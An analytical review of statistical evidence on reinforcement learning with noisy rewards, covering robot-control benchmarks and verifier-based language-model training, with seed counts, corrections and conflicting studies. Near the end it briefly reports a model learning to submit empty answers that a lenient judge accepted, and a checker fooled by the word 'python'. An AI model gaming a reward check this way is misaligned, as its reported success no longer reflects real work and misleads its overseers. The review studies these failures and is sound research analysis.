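Chen and colleagues mainly claim that their new method wins or ties in 44 of 48 settings. The settings combine four robots, three numbers of intervals (6, 10 and 16) and four noise weights (0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7), with 50 seeds each. A method ties if its mean reaches 95% of the best mean. The study compares GDRC with PPO and reward estimation, and DRC with those two and the surrogate reward. Recounting from the appendix gives 44 for GDRC, which matches the paper, and 45 for DRC, for which the paper reports 44.

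With a coefficient of variation of 0.3 and 50 seeds, the standard error of a difference between two means is 6% of the mean. The 5% tie margin is smaller than this, so whether two methods tie often depends on chance. If two methods are equally good, each wins or ties 80% of the time. This falls to 69% with three equal methods and 62% with four. A method that is truly 10% worse than its only competitor would still win or tie 20% of the time.

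If GDRC, PPO and reward estimation were equally good, each would win or tie in about 33 of the 48 settings. GDRC did so in 44, reward estimation in 12 and PPO in 6. The baselines' low counts are better evidence of a difference than GDRC's high count, because they are about 21 and 27 below the expected 33, while GDRC's is only about 11 above it.

### Correcting for many comparisons

The appendix gives a standard error for every mean, so readers can test each setting separately. But if the methods are equally good, 48 independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 91% chance of producing at least one false positive.

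The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 48 tests, the threshold becomes 0.00104, which keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less. The correction also reduces power, so with 50 seeds and a coefficient of variation of 0.3, the smallest difference a study can detect with 80% power rises from 17% to 25%.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/48, the next with 0.05/47, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Neither method requires the tests to be independent.

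The table compares GDRC with whichever of PPO and reward estimation scored higher, using Welch's test. Each row covers 12 settings.

| Noise weight | Win or tie | Highest mean | Significantly better, uncorrected | Bonferroni | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| All | 44 | 40 | 32 | 27 | 28 |

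HalfCheetah with six intervals at a weight of 0.7 is the only setting that passes Holm but not Bonferroni. Its p-value is 0.0014, below the threshold of 0.0024 that Holm's method applies after 27 other tests have passed. GDRC was not significantly worse in any setting, even without a correction.

The evidence for GDRC is strong under heavy noise. At a weight of 0.1, all three significant results come from Reacher. In the other nine settings at that weight, GDRC won or tied six times and had the highest mean three times, which is about what we would expect if the three methods were equally good.

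Even the 28 settings that pass Holm's test are not independent confirmations, because they share the same four robots, PPO code and baseline implementations. If that code handled reward estimation badly, GDRC would look better in every setting, and correcting for multiple testing could not reveal the problem. The three interval counts are also variations of one experiment. A claim about control tasks in general is based on a sample of four tasks, and even if GDRC won on all four, a two-sided sign test with one result per task would give p = 0.125.

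Outperforming the baselines also doesn't show how much performance a method still loses to noise. GDRC had the highest mean in all 12 Reacher settings, with scores from −8.2 to −40.1. PPO scored −4.9 with clean rewards, and a random policy scored −43.1 in Romoff and colleagues' measurements. In its worst Reacher setting, GDRC therefore lost 92% of the improvement over a random policy that PPO achieved with clean rewards. On HalfCheetah with 16 intervals and a noise weight of 0.7, GDRC scored 2054, which was more than 12 times the better baseline's score but 24% below its own score with clean rewards.

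### Does noise help PPO in Hopper?

PPO averaged 2122.6 on Hopper with clean rewards and 2699.2 with Gaussian noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that mild noise helps PPO explore. The noisy score averages three noise levels with 20 seeds each, and its standard error, inferred from the appendix, is 62 points. The clean score has no published standard error.

The gain of 577 points is nevertheless too large to be chance variation between seeds. PPO's standard deviation on Hopper with confusion-matrix noise was between 288 and 734 points. Even at the upper value, the gain is 4.8 standard errors if the clean runs used 50 seeds, and about 3.3 if they used 20. Fifty is more likely, because Chen and colleagues mention 50 seeds for a clean HalfCheetah score that also appears in the table of clean results. The gain would be non-significant only if the clean runs had a standard deviation of about 2,000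 points with 50 seeds, or 1,200 with 20.

All 11 settings with continuous noise also scored above the clean mean, the lowest at 2433.8. Every comparison uses the same clean arm, so the 11 gains are not independent evidence. If something other than noise lowered that arm's score, all 11 gains would be inflated. Two results give reason to suspect this. PPO scored 2126.0, almost exactly its clean score, when noise moved half of all rewards among 16 intervals. Reward estimation and GDRC scored 2689.2 and 2753.7 on clean rewards, so agents did not need noise to reach about 2700.

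Romoff and colleagues' data do not show the effect either. Their PPO agent's score fell from 1855 on clean rewards to 1690 at a noise level of 0.1, about as strong relative to the rewards as Chen and colleagues' Gaussian noise. With ten seeds and an assumed standard deviation of 500 points, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 635 points to a gain of 305. A 27% gain like Chen and colleagues' would have been about 500 points, which is outside this interval.

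A significant gain shows that these noisy runs outperformed these clean runs by more than seed variation explains, but not that exploration was the cause or that noise would help a PPO agent whose settings were better suited to clean rewards. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support for the exploration explanation in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, where they deliberately add zero-mean noise to rewards. They argue theoretically that the noise makes policies more diverse during training, and report that it improved PPO and SAC on a variety of tasks. To test the explanation on Hopper, a researcher could train clean and noisy arms side by side with new seeds, add a clean arm that takes more random actions, and measure how widely each agent explores.

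### Tables that disagree

The paper's main table for continuous noise has 36 averages, and the appendix has the individual results behind them. Averages recomputed from those results match 28 of the published ones to within rounding. The eight that don't match are all of GDRC's scores under the two kinds of uniform replacement noise.

The largest mismatch between the main table and the appendix is on HalfCheetah with replacements between −1 and 1. GDRC scores 2332.2 in the main table, 16% below PPO, but its appendix values average 2783.8, slightly above PPO. If the two tables came from separate sets of runs, the difference would be about three standard errors, so a change in the method or its settings is a more likely explanation than chance. On Walker2d, the main table is more favorable to GDRC than the appendix. With the appendix values, GDRC wins or ties in 11 of 12 comparisons under continuous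 noise, up from 10.

Readers cannot check the clean scores in this way because the appendix does not list them. Reward estimation's clean score on HalfCheetah, 2736.3, may be a copying error, since it is identical to PPO's score there under Gaussian noise. The appendix confirms the PPO score, so if either is wrong, it is the clean score.

### What more seeds cannot repair

In the control tasks, Chen and colleagues computed the surrogate reward with the true confusion matrix, which an agent would not have in practice. The method still did badly on some tasks. On HalfCheetah with six intervals and a noise weight of 0.1, it scored 1645, while uncorrected PPO scored 2535. The gap is 4.3 standard errors, so variation between seeds does not explain it.

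The surrogate reward has a scale factor that multiplies all corrected rewards. Wang and colleagues gave values for CartPole and Pendulum but not for the robots, so Chen and colleagues set it to 1. They argue that the factor strongly affects performance and can't be tuned without access to clean rewards. This is a fair criticism of the method as a practical tool, but the result only shows how the surrogate reward performs at one arbitrary scale, and another scale might perform better.

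The observed gap between two methods has three parts: the real difference between them, the difference in how well their settings suit the task, and chance variation between seeds. Adding seeds reduces only the last. If a better scale factor would add 500 points to one method's score, going from 50 seeds to 5,000 makes the estimate of the gap more precise but doesn't correct for the poor setting.

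Rounding may be another source of bias. Wang and colleagues' correction assigns one value to each interval, so it loses any differences between rewards within an interval. If Chen and colleagues applied it in the same way, this matters on HalfCheetah, where most early rewards fall into one of the six intervals. DRC avoids the problem by keeping each reward's position within its interval. The scores fit this explanation, since at a noise weight of 0.1 the surrogate reward's score rose from 1645 with six intervals to 2196 with ten and 2379 with 16.

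Chen and colleagues also repeated Wang and colleagues' two control tasks with the supplied scale factors and 50 seeds. This independent test of the surrogate reward gave mixed results with a known matrix. In a version of CartPole with a maximum score of 500, the surrogate reward lowered DQN's score by 130 points at a noise weight of 0.1 and raised it by 69 at 0.2. Both differences are statistically significant after Holm's correction for the four noise weights, but the changes at 0.3 and 0.4 are not.

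In Pendulum, Wang and colleagues found that the correction removed nearly all the damage at a weight of 0.7. In the repetition, DDPG scored −323 without the correction and −291 with it, a gain of less than one standard error. At 0.9, the correction made the score much worse, −1192 instead of −786. Different confusion matrices could explain part of the disagreement.

Tuning was also unequal in Romoff and colleagues' Atari experiments. They tried five learning rates for the reward network on Pong and used the best one for every game, while the baselines kept the standard settings for clean rewards. Training sometimes failed completely when the reward network started badly, which they fixed by blending in the observed reward early on. They made no comparable adjustment for noise to the baselines, such as lowering the learning rate.

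Chen and colleagues took their critics' learning settings from reward estimation without tuning them, but they compared design choices on the same robots they used for the main results. Estimating the reward range from the latest 20 rounds of training instead of all past data raised GDRC's clean score on HalfCheetah from 1668 to 2698. Choosing a design this way can favor the new method as much as tuning a learning rate can. A fairer comparison would give every method the same number of trial settings, choose among them on separate tasks, and use new seeds for the final test.

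### Control and game studies from 2025 and 2026

Few recent studies use as many seeds as Chen and colleagues did, and several use "noise" to mean something other than random errors in the training reward. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) trains agents on reward models learned from noisy feedback. It uses three seeds per noise level and describes performance as often "surprisingly robust". For one kind of feedback, agents on the Swimmer task did better with noise than without, which the paper attributes to a regularizing effect. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the noisy mean would be higher half the time even if noise had no effect, and the paper covers six tasks. A reward model can also turn random errors in feedback into systematic errors that a policy can exploit, so the results may not apply to noise in the reward itself.

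*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) studies shifted rewards. Its method removes parts of the reward that cannot change the ranking of policies, then trains against the worst remaining errors. In the robustness test for walking and running robots, random shifts during training can result in rewards for moving backward, which changes the task.

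*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) adds zero-mean noise while a planning program searches a trained agent for hidden triggers that an attacker planted. It reports that the detection rate stayed largely stable across 30 seeds. This result is evidence about a search method, not about learning from noisy rewards.

The last column of the table gives the smallest loss that each design could detect in one setting with 80% power, assuming a coefficient of variation of 0.3 and equal numbers of clean and noisy seeds.

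| Study and type of noise | Seeds | Clean comparison | Statistic and interval | Smallest detectable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, confusion matrix | 50 | Yes, without standard errors | Mean, standard error | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, continuous | 20 | Yes, without standard errors | Mean, standard error | 27% |
| *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, feedback | 3 | Optimal feedback | Learning curves | 92% |
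| Liu and colleagues, shifted rewards | 5 | Unshifted rewards | Mean, 95% interval | 61% |
| *Plan2Cleanse*, noise during search | 30 | Main experiment | Average detection rate | Not comparable |

Liu and colleagues' intervals suggest much less variation than assumed in the table. On HalfCheetah, their baseline scored 1386.7 ± 21.8, which implies a coefficient of variation below 2%. In Henderson and colleagues' data, PPO's coefficient of variation on the same task was 33%. Liu and colleagues report that their intervals cover five seeds, with 100 test episodes per policy. Treating all 500 episodes as independent could produce intervals this narrow, but so could unusually consistent training.

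Their results also include a difference that is statistically clear but practically small. On Walker2d with the reward shift at a radius of 3, their method scored −188 and the baseline −260, and the two intervals do not overlap. With unshifted rewards, they had scored 3386 and 2862, so both agents failed under the shift.

*Reward Inflation* (2026) gradually increases the scale of rewards during training. It tested SAC on four robots with Gaussian noise in the observations, rewards and actions. Noise made agents perform worse both with and without inflation, and those with inflation did about as well as the others or slightly better. If all three kinds of noise were present together, as the description suggests, the results cannot show how much of the loss came from reward noise. Measuring that would require a test with reward noise alone.

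## Noisy rewards in language-model training

Training a language model takes far more compute than training a simulated robot, so studies of reward noise in this field are limited to a few training runs. Many use large test sets or repeated answers instead, but neither measures how much results vary between training seeds. Figures below without a named source are this report's own calculations.

### How a checker trains a language model

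*Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions. A common algorithm for this is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, for example 16.
2. A checker compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it 1 for right or 0 for wrong.
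3. The program subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A limit called *clipping* keeps a single update from changing these probabilities too much.

Reward noise here means that the checker marks some answers incorrectly. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right. With correct marks, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If the checker rejects one of the right answers, that answer's advantage becomes −0.48, so the update makes a correct answer less likely.

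Real checkers reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition questions, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If these errors were random, the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers would shrink to 90% of its error-free size with the first checker and 50% with the second.

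Researchers add noise in different ways, so the same noise rate can do different amounts of harm. In one coding study from the survey, flipping all the marks for up to 15% of questions left the best score within 2 points of clean training, while flipping 10% of marks individually lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Other studies replace the reference answer with a wrong one, so the checker rewards the same wrong answer every time.

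### Training seeds, sampled answers and test questions

Besides the training seed, chance affects a language model's test score in two ways. The model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. A different set of test questions might also have been easier or harder.

The earlier variance formula for training runs and test episodes extends to this case. If a researcher trains n models and each model gives K answers to each of M questions, the variance of the average score is

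σ²(train)/n + σ²(question)/M + σ²(answer)/(nKM)

σ(train) is the spread of the models' true accuracies. σ(question) measures how much the chance of a right answer differs between questions, and σ(answer) measures the randomness of a single answer. Sampling more answers shrinks only the last term.

Suppose a model always solves half of 500 questions and solves each of the others 50% of the time, for an accuracy of 75%. Sampling the questions and answers produces a standard error of 1.9 percentage points with one answer per question and 1.1 with 64. If training runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, as *What Broke & Why* reports, increasing the number of answers from one to 64 reduces the total standard error for one training run only from 5.4 to 5.1. Averaging ten training runs, with one answer per question in each, would reduce it to 2.0.

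Some studies use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks its most likely next word. This removes the randomness in the answers, but not the uncertainty from training and the choice of test questions. At 75% accuracy on 500 questions, one model's score has a standard error of 1.9 points, and the difference between two independently tested models has a standard error of 2.7 points. AIME, a mathematics competition that many studies use as a test, has only 30 questions a year, so at 50% accuracy a score on one year's questions has a standard error of about 9 points.

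Published error bars often cover only part of this uncertainty. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) calculates its error bars from the accuracy and a test size of 100. At 75% accuracy, this gives 4.3 points regardless of how much the training runs varied.

### Ten evaluations of one model

The word "seed" can also mislead because it can refer to either training or evaluation. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested published models with up to 20 seeds each, without retraining them. These seeds changed the answers the finished models gave.

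On AIME 2024, the small model R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between evaluations. Averaging ten evaluations reduces the standard error from sampled answers to 1.5 points. But the choice of 30 questions contributes a separate standard error of 6.7 points, which more answers to the same questions cannot reduce. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluations on small tests. This is good advice for measuring one model, but repeated evaluations of that model don't show how well the training method would work with another seed.

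DeepScaleR, which another team trained from R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning, averaged 37.0% on the same test, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. Its lead of 8.3 points over R1-Distill-1.5B is 3.2 standard errors, so this version of DeepScaleR is clearly better on these questions. But if repeated training runs had a standard deviation of 5 points, the lead would be only 1.5 standard errors, too little to show that the training method reliably improves the model.

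Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant gain for several other models trained from R1-Distill-1.5B, including one family whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points. They also found that scores on AIME 2024 changed by up to 8 points when they ran the same model on different computer clusters. Researchers who use different hardware to test models trained with clean and noisy rewards could mistake a hardware effect for an effect of noise.

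### Comparing models on the same questions

Two models usually take the same test, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is

√((b + c − (b − c)²)/M)

b is the share of questions that only the clean-trained model solves, and c is the share that only the noise-trained model solves. If both models score 75% and their results are unrelated, they disagree on 37.5% of questions, which gives the standard error of 2.7 points above. If they disagree on only 15%, it falls to 1.7 points. Few readers can do this calculation, because it requires results for individual questions and most papers publish only averages.

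Pairing the questions doesn't reduce the variation from training. Two clean runs with different seeds would also give different results on some questions. A paired test on one clean and one noisy model can show that the two models differ, but not that the noise caused the difference.

### Judging the tolerance claims

The verdict rule from the control tasks needs a low and a high value for the run-to-run standard deviation. The high value here is 5 points. The low value comes from three models that different teams trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. These three models scored 76.5%, 76.9% and 79.4% on MATH-500 in Hochlehnert and colleagues' evaluation, which gives a standard deviation of 1.6 points. This is a rough guide, since there are only three models and they differ in training method as well as seed.

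With one run per arm and a test-set standard error of 2.7 points, a gap on MATH-500 must exceed 7 points at the low value and 15 at the high one. If the two models disagreed on only 15% of questions, these thresholds would fall to 5.5 and 14 points, but the conclusions below would not change.

#### Flipped marks

In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.8 points lower on MATH-500 with the marks flipped for 40% of questions than with correct marks. The claim that the loss is small is unresolved at a non-inferiority margin of 10% of the clean score, or 7.6 points, because even at the low spread the interval extends to a loss of 10.8 points. If the true loss is 3.8 points and the run-to-run standard deviation is 5, showing that the loss is below the margin would take about 22 seeds per arm.

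The share of the training gain lost to noise depends on the starting score. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B started at 4.82%, so the noise removed only 5% of the gain. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for the same untrained model on the same test. If that is the fairer baseline, the noise removed 34% of the gain. A model can score near zero because its answers aren't in the format the checker expects, and even very noisy training might correct that quickly.

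#### Random marks

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and assigned marks by coin flip. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 70.8% with these random marks and to 78.5% with correct marks, so random marks produced 74% of the gain from correct ones.

The rise from 49.4% is too large for seed variation to explain. Scores rose by 15 to 20 points in all four versions of the experiment, in which the chance of a positive mark ranged from 0.1% to 70%. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which can strengthen habits the model already has even when the marks carry no information. Without clipping, random marks gave no robust gain, and runs with different seeds could improve or get worse.

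However, the baseline is again in dispute. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the untrained model, which would reduce the gain from random marks to 6.5 points and the gain from correct marks to 14.2. The comparison is approximate because the trained models might also score higher under Hochlehnert and colleagues' evaluation settings. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the same problem with several reinforcement learning papers by comparing the papers' starting scores with official or standardized ones.

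Changing the prompt alone can make a similar difference. Shao and colleagues raised the untrained model's score to 64.4% by making each answer begin with a sentence about using Python. Their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the score by 19.4 points over the default. Studies of noisy training should therefore include the best score they can get from the untrained model by prompting.

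#### Wrong reference answers

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues used the model's own wrong answers as reference answers and rewarded answers that matched them. The model still reached 73.5%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes this result because many of the "wrong" answers were right. Some questions had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form.

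Filtering with language models and manual checks removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on wrong answers than when trained on right ones. When trained on wrong answers, it did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

A loss of 9.0 points exceeds the threshold at the low spread but not at the high one. The exact sizes are uncertain, because the appendix lists the loss on the same test as 8.6 points and the loss on AIME as 11.4 instead of 10.0. Averaged over the tests, the loss grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 with 100%. By the ordering argument used for A2C in Pong, even four scores, for 0%, 10%, 50% and 100% noise, would fall in this order by chance only 1 time in 24. Together, these results are fair evidence that heavy noise of this kind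 does harm, but not that 10% noise does.

Zhu and Kang also conclude that five improved algorithms fail to compensate for noise, because none beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all benchmarks at once. Showing no benefit is difficult for the same reason as showing no harm. Detecting a 3-point improvement would take about six seeds per arm at the low spread and 44 at the high one. Requiring an improvement on every benchmark makes it even easier to miss a real one.

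The table assumes one training run per arm for each model. The main text of *Spurious Rewards* does not state how many training seeds were used for its main results. Zhu and Kang's paper and Gupta and Joshi's summary of the work by Lv and colleagues do not give a number of seeds either. The survey warns that several central results in this literature come from a single seed or a single pairing of model and judge.

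| Claim | Model and noise | Test set | Clean score | Noisy score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues: the loss is small | Qwen2.5-7B, marks flipped for 40% of questions | MATH-500 | 75.9% | 72.0% | Unresolved |
| Shao and colleagues: random marks improve the model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random marks | MATH-500 | 78.5% | 70.8% | Supported if the untrained score is 49.4%, unresolved if it is 64.3% |
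| Shao and colleagues: wrong answers work nearly as well as right ones | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all reference answers labeled wrong | MATH-500 | 78.5% | 73.5% | Unresolved |
| Zhu and Kang: wrong answers do harm | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 100% wrong reference answers | MATH-500 | Not in the text | 9.0 points below clean | Unresolved on this test alone |
| Zhu and Kang: human labeling errors do harm | Five large models, 62% of examples with errors | 498 database questions | Not in the text | 5.7 to 12.1 points below clean | Supported |

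### Do the studies contradict each other?

Gupta and Joshi argue that the claim that training tolerates noise and the claim that noise is destructive concern different kinds of noise. Lv and colleagues flipped marks at random, while Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model already tended to give. Training on such answers reinforces the model's mistakes, and Zhu and Kang found that the model earned 149% more reward on the noisy data than on the clean data. They consider random flips unrealistic because a rule-based checker gives the same answer the same mark every time.

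The kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. It reports that with up to 30% wrong answers, test scores mostly stayed close to those from clean training. Qwen tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science, but Llama degraded at 50%, as did Qwen on graph problems.

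The two studies may not disagree at low noise rates. A loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers is either "close to clean" or a measurable penalty, depending on the standard, and a single pair of runs cannot distinguish it from zero. No one can say which study is right until both are judged by the same margin.

The evidence for corrections also depends on the kind of noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* tests two corrections with artificial noise and with the errors of real checkers. If each score is an average of five training runs, as assumed here, variation between runs alone requires a gap between scores of 2.0 points at the low spread or 6.2 at the high one. Gupta and Joshi report that one correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected right answers because of their format, which exceeds both thresholds.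 With real checkers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points, which does not settle whether correction helps. The same correction failed in Zhu and Kang's experiments even when they supplied the true noise rate, probably because it assumes that errors do not depend on the question.

Comparing kinds of error takes even more runs. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiments, a checker that mostly rejected right answers led to a score of 16.0, compared with 14.6 for one that mostly accepted wrong answers and had the same gap in average reward. Gupta and Joshi conclude that accepting wrong answers does more harm. Detecting a difference of 1.4 points with 80% power would take about 22 seeds per arm at the low spread and 200 at the high one.

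### The base model as a random factor

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family. This matters because models respond differently to noise. As mentioned earlier, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate lower than one Qwen2.5-7B tolerated. In another study in the survey, random flips reduced performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model. Shao and colleagues found that random marks rarely helped Llama or OLMo, an open model family.

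Shao and colleagues offer one reason for the difference. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% on answers with code and 28.0% on answers without. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code to 90% or more. Llama and OLMo models lacked this useful habit. When Shao and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct begin its answers with the sentence about Python, its score fell by 21.6 points.

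Other researchers suspect that Qwen had seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests this by repeating the experiments with random and inverted marks. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this problem, only correct marks gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorization, while *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random marks mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. More seeds on MATH-500 would not settle this dispute, because every run would start from the same possibly contaminated model.

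To support a claim about language models in general, researchers therefore have to treat the base model as a random factor, like the noise matrices in the control tasks. Suppose the true loss from noise has a standard deviation of 10 points across base models, and scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across training runs on the same model. A researcher has enough compute for ten clean and ten noisy runs. Using all 20 on one model gives a standard error of 10.2 points for the average loss across models, although the standard error calculated from the variation between runs alone would be 2.2. Using one clean and one noisy run on each of ten models gives a standard error of 3.9.

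The models should come from different families. Shao and colleagues found that models within a family generally responded alike, so four Qwen models provide much less evidence than four unrelated ones.

### When a few runs are enough

Detecting a very large effect takes few runs. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Variation between seeds could not plausibly produce such a drop in an otherwise stable training setup. One run is enough to show that this error can ruin training, but not how often it does.

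Smaller effects can also be convincing if they recur across models. Zhu and Kang trained five models, ranging from 32 to 685 billion parameters, to translate questions into database queries. They used 600 examples from a public dataset and compared the original labels with a version that corrected errors in 372 of the examples. All five models did worse with the original labels, by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

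A t-test on the five differences gives a p-value below 0.007 for any set of values with this range. The test does not assume a run-to-run standard deviation, because the spread of the five differences across models already includes variation between seeds. Two of the five models are from the Qwen family, and all five share training examples and test questions. The result is therefore good evidence that these labeling errors do harm across models, but weaker evidence about other datasets.

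Running one seed on each of several models works less well when noise makes only some runs collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a language model served as the judge and sometimes accepted empty answers. On one mathematics dataset, five of ten seeds collapsed, mostly because the model being trained learned to submit empty answers. With one seed, the researchers would have had an even chance of seeing no problem. Even with ten seeds, the true collapse rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.
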